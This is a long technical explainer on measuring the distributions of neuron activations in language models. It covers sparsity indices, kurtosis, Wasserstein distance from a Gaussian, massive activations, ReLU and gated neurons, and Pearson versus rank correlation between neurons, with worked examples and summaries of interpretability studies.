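$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^n \frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_t a_t}\cdot\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}$$

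The Treves–Rolls index, from neuroscience, falls as activity becomes sparser, while the other two rise. For an on-off neuron, the Treves–Rolls index equals the firing rate. If the neuron fires on 2% of tokens and its active values follow an exponential distribution, the index is 1%, because the larger values account for most of the activity. So it works as a firing rate that takes activation size into account and doesn't need a threshold. With many tokens, the Hoyer index is almost exactly 1 minus the square root of the Treves–Rolls index, so there's no reason to report both.

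Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria. One criterion, which they call Robin Hood, is that moving some activity from a large value to a smaller one should lower the sparsity. Another is that repeating the whole dataset should leave the sparsity unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer index failed only the repetition criterion, and its error disappears as the dataset grows.

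Kurtosis met three of the criteria. Their version doesn't subtract the mean and lacks the factor $n$. Restoring the factor would fix the problem with repeated data but not the Robin Hood failure. In the list (0.3, 1, 2), moving 0.01 from the 1 to the 0.3 makes the values more equal, but this version of kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. They also found that kurtosis rises steeply only when the data are already very sparse, as it does in the table above.

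Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change kurtosis, which gives it an advantage over all three indices for language models. For example, a GELU neuron whose pre-activation is −1.5 at rest and 3 on 0.1% of tokens has activations of about −0.1 and 3. It is still an on-off neuron, and its kurtosis is still 998. But the indices need non-negative values, so the analyst would have to use magnitudes, and the many small resting values add up to far more than the rare large ones. The Gini index falls from 0.999 to about 0.03, and the Treves–Rolls index rises from 0.001 to about 0.56. Subtracting the median before taking magnitudes fixes this.

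### Histograms with a logarithmic count axis

On an ordinary histogram, the active tokens of a rare neuron are invisible. If the tallest bar stands for 10 million tokens, a bar for 10,000 is a thousandth of its height. Plotting the logarithm of the counts makes both visible, and also makes the shape of the tail easy to recognise. If counts in the tail fall off as $e^{-x/b}$, then

$$\log(\text{count}) = \text{constant} - \frac{x}{b}$$

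which is a straight line with slope $-1/b$. A Gaussian's logarithm contains $-x^2/2s^2$, so it curves downwards ever more steeply. A tail that flattens out as it goes is heavier than exponential. For example, if the counts are 100,000 at $x = 2$, 1,000 at $x = 4$ and 10 at $x = 6$, the tail is exponential and falls by a factor of ten per unit.

Bars at the far end of the plot can be unreliable because they contain few tokens. A bar with four tokens has a random error of about 50%, and more if the tokens come from the same document.

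Histograms of GELU activations also have a peak caused by the function itself rather than the text. GELU is almost flat near its minimum, so it maps a wide range of pre-activations to activations very close to −0.17. This creates a peak even if the pre-activations are normally distributed. Pre-activations are therefore better for judging the distribution's shape.

### Fitting a shape

Instead of judging the curve by eye, an analyst can fit several standard shapes and compare how well each predicts the data. The measure is the log-likelihood, $\sum_t \log f(a_t)$, where $f$ is the fitted density. The usual candidates are

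$$f_{\text{Gauss}} = \frac{e^{-(a-m)^2/2s^2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad f_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{e^{-|a-m|/b}}{2b}, \qquad f_{\text{logistic}} = \frac{e^{-(a-m)/c}}{c\,(1+e^{-(a-m)/c})^2}$$

When density is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the Laplace distribution has straight sides that meet at a sharp peak, and the logistic has a similar shape with a rounded peak. Their kurtoses are 6 and 4.2. The best Gaussian fit uses the mean and standard deviation of the data, and the best Laplace fit uses the median $m$ and the mean absolute distance from it, $b$. The logistic fit needs a numerical search. All three distributions have two parameters, so none can fit better just by having more of them.

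With the best parameters, the average log-likelihood per token is $-\log s - 1.419$ for the Gaussian and $-\log 2b - 1$ for the Laplace. The Laplace therefore fits better when $b/s$ is below about 0.76. This ratio is about 0.80 for Gaussian data and 0.71 for Laplace data.

The candidate with the highest likelihood may still describe the neuron badly. An on-off neuron that is on with probability $p = 0.001$ has $b = 0.001$ and $s \approx 0.032$, so $b/s \approx 0.03$ and the Laplace has a far higher likelihood than the Gaussian, even though the neuron takes only two values and has no exponential tail. Comparing likelihoods only ranks the candidates, so the analyst still has to plot the best one over the histogram to see whether it fits.

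### Why significance tests reject every shape

With many tokens, a test of fit is a poor way to judge whether the winner is good enough, because it rejects a shape for even a tiny misfit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the fraction of tokens below a value and the fraction that the fitted shape predicts. It rejects the shape at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt n$, assuming independent tokens and a shape fixed in advance. This limit is 0.136 with a hundred tokens and 0.00136 with a million. A logistic distribution, which most people couldn't tell from a Gaussian by eye, has a gap of about 0.023 from the Gaussian, well below the first limit and far above the second. At 100 million tokens, even a perfect Gaussian fails after rounding to bfloat16, because the rounding alone creates gaps of about 0.001 and the limit is 0.000136.

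With enough tokens the test rejects every distribution, so the size of the gap from a Gaussian is what matters. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) accepted any distribution whose gap was below 0.1. They studied residual dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B, which they call neurons, on text about one concept at a time. On most of their datasets almost all of the dimensions passed, and the researchers concluded that the distributions are approximately normal.

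The limit of 0.1 is too loose to support much of that. A Laplace distribution, with a gap of about 0.06, would pass. So would a neuron that follows a unit Gaussian on 99.9% of tokens and has an activation of 10 on the other 0.1%. Its gap is less than 0.02, but its kurtosis is about 10.7, and an analyst looking for specialised neurons would want to find it. The average kurtosis Haider and colleagues report ranges from 3.2 to 4.0 depending on the dataset, and the top of that range is closer to a logistic distribution than to a Gaussian. Their average skew is close to zero, but positive and negative skews cancel in an average, so individual distributions may still be asymmetric.

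### Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap depends on only one point of the distribution. The Wasserstein distance uses all of it, by measuring how far one would have to move the values, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, standardise each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and compute

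$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left|F^{-1}(u) - \Phi^{-1}(u)\right| du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the neuron's $u$-quantile and $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ is the unit Gaussian's. They also considered other measures, including entropy, and found this one the most effective at separating oddly shaped neurons from the rest.

To estimate the distance from a Gaussian, the analyst sorts the $n$ standardised values, pairs the $k$-th smallest with the Gaussian quantile at $(k-\tfrac12)/n$, and averages the absolute differences. For the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, the Gaussian quantiles are −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15. The differences are 0.15, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.15, and their average is about 0.42. This is a crude approximation because it uses only four points. With many tokens split evenly between −1 and 1, the distance is 0.54.

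Some reference values help in reading the numbers. A standardised logistic distribution is about 0.06 from the Gaussian and a Laplace about 0.15. Sawmya and colleagues show a randomly chosen neuron of Llama-2-7B at 0.050 and an unusual one at 0.524. The first is closer to a Gaussian than a logistic distribution is, while the second is about as far away as the pure two-valued example. (They call neurons with especially large distances Wasserstein neurons.)

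The two-peaked neuron has almost the lowest possible kurtosis but a large Wasserstein distance. However, the distance hardly distinguishes between on-off neurons that fire rarely. Those that fire on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens have distances of about 0.76, 0.85 and 0.82, while their kurtosis rises from 8 to 998. Kong and colleagues found that the two measures pick out mostly different neurons in practice. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they listed the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance and the top 1% by how far kurtosis was from 3. The reported overlaps work out to between 22 and 63 shared neurons out of 143, depending on the layer.

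The outlier at 100 standard deviations raises $W_1$ by only about 0.004, and most of that rise comes from its slightly inflating the standard deviation used for standardising. *Non-equilibrium physics* gives the general version of the distance, which raises the differences to a power $k$, averages them, and takes the $k$-th root.

*Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) uses $k = 2$ to study the memory capacity of simple networks. With $k = 2$, the same outlier produces a distance of about 0.095, so $k = 1$ is safer for activations.

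### Distributions conditional on a label

None of these summaries uses the content of the text. To relate a neuron to that content, the analyst labels tokens of one kind, such as digits or plural nouns, and summarises the neuron's activations on labelled and unlabelled tokens separately. The distribution within each group can have quite a different shape from the pooled distribution. For example, if a neuron's activations are Gaussian with mean 2 on code and mean −2 on prose, both with standard deviation 1, the kurtosis is 3 within each group but about 1.7 for an even mixture of the two.

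Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's variance a label explains. If $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label $y = 1$, their score is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(a \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(a)}$$

The score is 1 if the activation is constant within each group and 0 if the two groups have the same mean. Neuron A from the first section (4 on "Paris", 2 on "Rome", 0 on the other four tokens) has a variance of $14/6 \approx 2.33$. With the label "city name", the variance is 1 among the two cities and 0 among the other four tokens, so the weighted average of the two is $1/3$ and the score is $1 - 0.33/2.33 \approx 0.86$. The score equals the squared Pearson correlation between the activation and the label.

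They ran several hundred such tests on each neuron, with labels taken from the spelling of tokens and from a part-of-speech tagger. Shifting the labels by one position revealed neurons that respond to the previous token instead of the current one. The tests require storing only a count for each label, and a mean and a sum of squared deviations for each neuron and label. For 300 labels and GPT2-medium, that takes about 470 MB.

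A low score can mean that the label is too broad. Suppose an on-off neuron fires on all JavaScript, which is 0.1% of the text, and the label is "code", which covers 10%. The score is only 0.009, because the neuron doesn't fire on 99% of the code. A neuron that fires equally often on two unrelated rare features gets about 0.5 for each. Reporting the fraction of active tokens that have the label and the fraction of labelled tokens that activate the neuron helps explain a low score. For the JavaScript neuron and the label "code", these fractions are 100% and 1%.

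Analysts can also compare other summaries, such as kurtosis, across labels. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that matter to one language. They computed each neuron's kurtosis separately on English, Chinese and Vietnamese text, using estimates of the neuron's contribution to the output instead of its activations. They selected neurons with a high kurtosis in only one language as candidates, then set them to zero. Zeroing the Vietnamese candidates reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 36%. But zeroing the Vietnamese candidates also reduced accuracy on an English test from 46% to 35%, so they contributed substantially to performance in English too.

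## What activation distributions look like in trained models

Some researchers describe activation distributions in trained models as Gaussian, while others report heavy tails. They disagree partly because they measure different things. Residual dimensions, ReLU neurons and gated neurons have differently shaped distributions, and a histogram may also combine hundreds of dimensions that would look quite different if plotted separately.

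### The residual stream: Gaussian or heavier?

A histogram of the values in GPT-2's residual stream at one layer looks like a bell curve with a few extreme outliers. In fits to GPT-2 and Pythia models, the logistic distribution and its close relatives usually fitted best, and GPT-2 often needed even heavier tails. These results mostly supported earlier sceptics of a Gaussian fit, who had argued that the histograms' tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's, and that a logistic describes them better. The usual argument for expecting a Gaussian is the central limit theorem, because each value is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons and many attention heads, and a sum of many weakly related terms tends towards a Gaussian.

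Gaussian and logistic distributions differ mainly in the far tails. Among a million values, the expected number more than five standard deviations from the mean is about 0.6 for a Gaussian and about 230 for a logistic.

For some purposes the Gaussian is close enough. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, use it to decide which stored information a model can delete while processing a long text. An attention block compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k$ stored for each earlier token, and the weight of each earlier token depends on $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If the residual stream is Gaussian, so are the queries. With mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the average over future queries is

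$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{q\cdot k/\sqrt d}\right] = \exp\left(\frac{\mu\cdot k}{\sqrt d} + \frac{k^\top \Sigma k}{2d}\right)$$

so the program can estimate a key's future importance before any of those queries exist. Deleting half of the stored keys and values this way lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a long-text benchmark only from 95.3 to 94.7. Devoto and colleagues also plot the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at two layers and describe it as "mostly normally distributed".

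However, the method's success is weak evidence about how single dimensions are distributed, because $q\cdot k$ is a weighted sum over many dimensions, and such sums are usually closer to a Gaussian than their terms are. The method also only has to rank the keys correctly, so it can tolerate some error in the tails.

### How pooling creates heavy tails

The GPT-2 and Pythia histograms pool all the residual dimensions of a layer, and pooling can produce heavy tails by itself. Suppose half of the dimensions are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half are Gaussian with standard deviation 3, all with mean 0. The average fourth power is $(3 + 243)/2 = 123$ and the average variance is $(1+9)/2 = 5$, so the kurtosis of the pooled values is

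$$\frac{123}{5^2} = 4.92$$

This is higher than the logistic's 4.2, but none of the dimensions has heavy tails. Standard deviations of 1 and 2.1 would be enough to match the logistic.

A few dimensions with unusual means have a much larger effect. If 766 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have mean 0, one has mean 50 and one has mean −50, and all are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the pooled kurtosis is about 289. An analyst who saw only the pooled histogram might conclude that ordinary dimensions occasionally take extreme values, when the extreme values all come from two dimensions that consistently have them.

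To avoid this error, the analyst can compute the kurtosis of each dimension separately or standardise each dimension before pooling. Mixing can also produce a heavy tail within one dimension if its spread depends on the text. A dimension with standard deviation 1 on prose and 3 on code also has a kurtosis of 4.92 over an even mixture. This heavy tail is a real property of the dimension, but computing separate statistics for prose and code shows that it comes from the difference in spread.

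Haider and colleagues computed kurtosis for one dimension and one concept at a time, so their averages of 3.2 to 4.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, mentioned in the last section, are more informative than the pooled fits. These averages suggest that the typical dimension has slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. In GPT-2, they found that kurtosis moved steadily towards 3 in later layers. So "nearly Gaussian" describes most single dimensions fairly well, and the much heavier tails in pooled histograms probably come in part from differences between dimensions.

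### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Some residual dimensions have unusually large values. Outlier dimensions have them at nearly every token and from layer to layer. Massive activations are much larger but appear at only a few tokens, mostly the first token of the sequence and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. They can be in the hundreds or thousands when most values in the same vector are around 1 or smaller. They appear in the same few dimensions, at nearly the same size, whatever the text is about.

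A massive activation shrinks the values in the other dimensions during the normalisation step before each block. In many models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its values. Suppose a vector has 4,096 values with a root mean square of 0.5, so that normalisation scales them to a typical size of 1. If one value is instead 2,000, the root mean square is about $2{,}000/\sqrt{4{,}096} \approx 31$, and the other values shrink to about 0.016. The next block then receives almost the same input at that token regardless of the word, so its neurons have nearly constant activations there. Those activations can be large, which is one reason to leave the first token out of the statistics.

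Setting massive activations to zero can ruin a model's predictions, even though it changes only a handful of numbers. Replacing them with their average value over many texts does little harm, which suggests that the model relies on them as constants that carry little information about the text. Normalisation helps explain the damage from zeroing. In the example, removing the value of 2,000 would make all the other values at that token about 60 times larger in the next block's input, a scale that did not occur in training. Zeroing the outlier dimensions of GPT-2 also raises its prediction error sharply, which shows that the model depends on these dimensions but does not show what they do.

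### Dead, token and position neurons in ReLU models

GPT-2's neurons mostly have near-Gaussian pre-activations, but a ReLU sets every negative value in such a distribution to zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, the main survey of ReLU neurons, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which neurons were active in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their figures show how much can be learned from a neuron's firing rate alone, though they are mainly of historical interest because few recent models use ReLU.

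In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons didn't fire on any of the more than 20 million tokens. These dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, where the other neurons also fired least often. A neuron that seems dead may just fire very rarely. If the tokens were independent, a neuron that never fired on 20 million of them could still fire on up to about 1 in 7 million (at 95% confidence). Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the true limit is higher.

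Some neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, and most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The detectors in each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000, so different layers mostly detected different tokens.

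The output vector that the "weather" neuron adds to the residual stream raises the scores of words that might come next, such as "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. The researchers interpret this as the model removing the current word from the stream to make room for a prediction of the next one.

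Other neurons responded to a token's position in the sequence and ignored its content. To find them, the researchers measured the mutual information between position and firing. If $f_p$ is the neuron's firing rate at position $p$, $f$ is its overall firing rate and $T$ is the number of positions, this is

$$I = \frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

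The mutual information $I$ between a neuron's firing and its position in the sequence is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. A neuron that is always on in the first half of the sequence and always off in the second half has $I = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. One study used sequences of 2,048 tokens and called a neuron positional if $I$ was above 0.05. This threshold misses some neurons that fire rarely, because $I$ can't be larger than the entropy of the firing itself. For example, a neuron that fires at each of the first ten positions and nowhere else depends entirely on position, but its $I$ is only about 0.03.

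In the smaller models, many positional neurons switched on and off repeatedly along the sequence. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model had ten whose active ranges were shifted copies of one another and together covered every position. Models above about 6.7 billion parameters had no positional neurons that switched repeatedly, and theirs were active over broader ranges. An ordinary histogram would not show any of this, because a neuron that is on for the first half of every sequence has the same histogram as one that is on for a random half of the tokens.

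The 350-million-parameter model in the family had no dead neurons and little sign of the token detectors. It applies normalisation after each block, whereas the others apply it before. One exception can't prove that this difference is the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that firing rates carry over between architectures.

### Gated neurons have two tails

The activation of a GELU or gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so "dead" has no natural definition for these neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, plotted the activations of a neuron in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has gated MLPs. The histogram had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides, and a mixture of Laplace distributions fitted it better than a Gaussian.

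Write $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ for the gate's pre-activation and $u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ for the second linear value. When $g$ is large and positive, the gate function hardly changes it, so the activation is approximately

$$gu = \tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the residual stream points along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$ and strongly negative when it points along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$. These two directions are nearly orthogonal in the models Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, so they treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. In the neuron they plotted, the gate was positive for most of the activity, and $u$ was positive about as often as negative.

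The heavy tails alone don't show that the neuron is selective, because multiplying two numbers creates them. If $g$ and $u$ were independent Gaussians with mean 0, their product would have a kurtosis of $3 \times 3 = 9$. With a ReLU in the gate, the kurtosis would be 18, the same as for an on-off neuron that fires on about 5% of tokens. A gated neuron that responds to nothing in particular could therefore look specialised in a ranking by kurtosis. It's safer to look at the distributions of $g$ and $u$ separately, or to compare the neuron's kurtosis with that of a product of two Gaussians.

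Recording only the largest and smallest activations can also miss what a gated neuron does. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that sorts each neuron's activations by the signs of $g$ and $u$, and records how often each of the four combinations occurs, along with the 16 strongest examples. They ran it on OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using about 20 million tokens of text.

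The output vector of one neuron in the final layer promotes the word "again". Its two input vectors are similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected $g$ and $u$ to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. But $g$ was positive and $u$ negative on 67.7% of tokens, and the strongest of these activations mostly came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "later". The two combinations with positive $u$ had no obvious pattern.

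The clearest pattern came when the gate and $u$ were both negative, which happened on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest of these activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". They never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of the top and bottom examples would have left them out. Activations with a negative gate are small because Swish never goes below about −0.28. For such an activation to reach 1.58, $u$ must be about −5.6 or lower.

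### Do Wasserstein neurons have a special function?

These examples start from a neuron and describe its distribution. To test whether a distribution's shape predicts a neuron's function, researchers have to select neurons by shape alone and then change them. Kong and colleagues did this with Wasserstein neurons, whose pre-activations have a distribution unusually far from Gaussian. In gated models, they used the gate's pre-activation, $g$.

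The shape plausibly matters because a neuron whose distribution has two separate peaks has to give very different values to some inputs, even if those inputs are similar. For random pairs of tokens, the researchers computed the ratio of the distance between a neuron's two pre-activations to the distance between the two input vectors. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they listed the top 1% of neurons by the average of this ratio and the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. The two lists shared between 67% and 83% of their neurons. One such neuron in Pythia 1.4B gives "for" and "the" very different values although their input vectors are close. For most of the pairs it separated most strongly, both values were negative.

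This led them to test the negative side by setting negative pre-activations to zero in the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest Wasserstein distances. One control did the same to 1% of neurons chosen at random. The other did it to the most Gaussian neurons, adding neurons until the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) had risen as much as in the main test. Matching that rise required 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

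Two collections of sentence pairs, TSE and BLiMP, test grammar. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't. The model is correct when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table also gives the average score on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
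| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | Other eight | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | Other eight | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
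| | Other eight | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing the Wasserstein neurons reduced accuracy on TSE almost to chance but lowered scores on the other benchmarks much less. Changing the Gaussian neurons had the opposite effect. The matched perplexity rules out the explanation that grammar is simply the first ability to fail in a damaged model.

Qwen's grammar scores fell somewhat more under the Wasserstein change than under the matched control, but so did its average on the other eight benchmarks, so the separation between grammar and other abilities is clear in only two of the three models. The large effects are also mostly on TSE, which covers only three kinds of grammatical dependency. On the much broader BLiMP, the largest drop was 5.4 points.

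The model's later computations depend on the sign of the negative values, not only their size. In another experiment, reversing the sign of the negative Swish outputs for the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons in each layer raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, which was worse than setting them to zero. However, setting these neurons' positive pre-activations to zero did more damage than doing the same to the negative ones.

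The experiments show that Wasserstein distance is useful for choosing neurons to study, but not that the shape of the distribution itself causes the effect. A neuron with an unusual distribution may also differ in other ways, such as the length of its output vector or how often its gate is negative. A control group of Gaussian neurons matched on these properties would help isolate the effect of shape. The distance also doesn't identify what an individual neuron does. In one layer of Pythia 1.4B, the researchers found separate Wasserstein neurons that distinguished numerals, determiners, punctuation and the word "and" from other tokens.

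### Do different ranges carry different concepts?

Haider and colleagues suggest that when one residual dimension responds to several concepts, each concept has its own range of values. For example, a dimension might typically be near 2 on business news and near 4 on sports news. If so, one could remove the business information by changing only values near 2.

For each dimension and concept they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over texts about that concept, and took the range

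$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

which contains about 98.8% of a Gaussian. They then set a dimension to zero only when its value fell in the range, and compared this with setting it to zero every time. They made the change near the end of the network, in the 30% of dimensions with the highest activations for the concept in Llama-3.2-3B, and in 50% of them in versions of GPT-2 and BERT trained for the classification tasks.

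On AG-News, a set of articles in four categories, both methods almost completely removed the chosen category from Llama's answers, lowering accuracy on that category by 93 to 94 percentage points. Llama's accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with full zeroing and 48 with the range. GPT-2's fell by 16 and 6 points, respectively, and BERT's did not fall with either method. Llama's perplexity on general text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full zeroing but only to 8.0 with the range.

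The range method does less harm, but this is partly guaranteed by its design, because it zeroes only some of the values that full zeroing removes. If the distributions are Gaussian, about 99% of the values on texts about the chosen category fall in the range, so the two methods do nearly the same thing on those texts. On other texts, the range method leaves values outside the range unchanged. Zeroing an equal number of values at random would show how much of the benefit comes from the ranges and how much from changing fewer values.

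The ranges are also wide. If two categories have Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart, the range for one category contains 93% of the other's values. The means have to be 2.5 standard deviations apart for the range to exclude half of them. The loss of 48 points in Llama suggests that the categories overlap a lot. These experiments support the claim that different concepts shift the average value of a dimension, but not the stronger claim that each concept has a separate range. Since they concern residual dimensions, they don't establish either claim for MLP neurons.

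### What a histogram leaves out

There is better evidence that a neuron's moderate activations can mean something different from its largest ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored neurons in Gemma 3 4B by how easily a judge could tell the texts that activated them from texts that activated other units. They compared these scores with those of features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP block with only a few units active at a time. When the texts came from the top of each unit's activation distribution, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from all parts of the distribution, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

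The transcoder often had features that closely matched single neurons, but these features were typically active only about a third as often as their neurons. One interpretation is that the matching feature captures only the neuron's clearest responses, while other features capture the rest. An analyst who labels a neuron from its top 20 examples may be describing only those clearest responses.

Even a perfect description of a neuron's activation distribution can't identify what the neuron responds to. If a corpus contains equal amounts of French and JavaScript, a neuron that fires at 1 on French and a neuron that fires at 1 on JavaScript have the same histogram, and therefore the same mean, kurtosis, Gini index and Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian. Randomly shuffling a neuron's activations across all the tokens would leave these numbers unchanged, even though the activations would no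 longer be related to the text. Pearson correlation does depend on whether two neurons fire on the same tokens. In that corpus, it would be slightly negative for the French and JavaScript neurons, and 1 for two neurons that both fire on French.

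## Measuring the association between two neurons

Most studies that compare neurons in pairs use the Pearson correlation. It's a reasonable default, but it doesn't show whether one neuron fires only when another does, or how often two neurons would fire together by chance. Other measures do, and several come from corpus linguistics, where researchers use them to find words that tend to occur together. These measures can give completely different results for the same pair of neurons.

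### Pearson correlation and shared outliers

Dravid and colleagues write the Pearson correlation in a form that shows what each token contributes:

$$r = \frac1n\sum_t \frac{a_t-\bar a}{s_a}\cdot\frac{b_t-\bar b}{s_b}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two standard deviations. A token on which either neuron is near its mean adds almost nothing, and a token on which both are 10 standard deviations above their means adds 100 to the sum. A small fraction of the tokens can therefore determine the result for neurons that rarely fire.

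Suppose two unrelated neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, except that both take the value 100 on one token in a thousand, as might happen at positions with massive activations. The shared value adds about 10 to their covariance and about 10 to each variance, so they correlate at about $10/11 \approx 0.91$. Dropping those tokens returns the correlation to zero. In general, if both neurons take the value $h$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens, then

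$$r = \frac{\varepsilon h^2}{1+\varepsilon h^2}$$

If two neurons share a value on one token in a thousand, a value of 32 is enough for a correlation of 0.5, while a value of 10 gives only 0.09.

The same formula applies when the association is real. If two neurons both take the value 10 on the 1% of tokens that are about chess, and are unrelated elsewhere, they correlate at 0.5. A pair with a shared artefact can have the same coefficient, so the analyst has to list the tokens with the largest products and check whether they are about chess or are all the first token of a sequence. Even a real association may be indirect, with both neurons following a third variable. Partial correlation can help to test for this.

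Correlations between related neurons can be quite low. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small models and looked for neurons selective for roles such as the agent of an action or its time. Neurons selective for the same role correlated at about 0.24, compared with about 0.10 for neurons selective for different roles. At a correlation of 0.24, a straight-line fit from one neuron accounts for less than 6% of the other's variance. The gap between the two correlations may partly reflect how they chose the neurons. They took those with the largest weights on principal components, which are directions along which many neurons vary together, so some correlation within a group was likely from the start.

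### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank in the column and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this comes to

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_t$ is the difference between the two ranks at token $t$. An activation of 100 counts no more than one of 4 if both are the largest in their columns, so the pair with the shared outlier has a rank correlation of only about 0.003.

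This resistance to outliers also hides real associations between neurons that rarely activate. If the same fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens activates two neurons most strongly, and the neurons are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is $3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, regardless of the size of the activations. For the two chess neurons it is 0.03, because both are at rest on 99% of the tokens and their ranks on those tokens are noise.

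If the chess neurons were ReLU neurons that were exactly zero at rest, all the resting tokens would tie. Tied values usually get their average rank, so the rank correlation would be almost exactly 1. A GELU neuron is almost never at exactly zero, so its resting values don't tie, and even the difference between −0.10 and −0.12 affects the rank correlation.

Rank correlation is best when both neurons vary on most tokens and their relationship is increasing but curved. If $a$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and $b = e^a$, the Pearson correlation is 0.76 and the rank correlation is 1. Exact ranks require sorting each neuron's activations, which is impossible when the program discards activations as it goes. A second run can approximate the ranks by using the stored histograms to convert each activation to a rank.

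### Pre-activations or activations

The nonlinear function changes correlations, negative ones the most. The table shows how ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, changes the correlation between two neurons whose pre-activations are Gaussian with mean 0.

| Correlation of pre-activations | Correlation of ReLU activations |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 |
| −1 | −0.47 |

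Even two neurons with exactly opposite values before the ReLU have a correlation of only −0.47 after it, because on every token the ReLU sets one of them to zero, whatever the value of the other.

Pre-activations show whether two neurons respond to similar inputs, and activations show whether they add to the residual stream at the same time. Pre-activations are much cheaper to correlate within a layer, because each one is a weighted sum of the same inputs plus a constant. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's normalised input, then

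$$\mathrm{cov}(z_a, z_b) = w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two neurons' input weights. For GPT2-medium, $\Sigma$ is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, and together with the weights it gives the correlations for all 8.4 million pairs of neurons in the layer. There is no such shortcut for activations.

### What a signed maximum misses

To find a neuron's best match in another model, Gurnee and colleagues took the largest correlation without taking absolute values, so they would choose an unrelated neuron at 0.1 over one at −0.9. This probably made little difference to their results, since strong negative correlations between rarely active neurons are almost impossible. Two on-off neurons that each fire on 1% of tokens and never fire together correlate at only −0.01.

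Choosing the match with the largest signed correlation works less well for pre-activations, which can have strong negative correlations, and for gated neurons, whose signs are partly arbitrary. If training sets these signs at random, this method will miss about half of the true matches between two gated models. Ranking candidates by $|r|$ and storing the sign separately avoids this problem.

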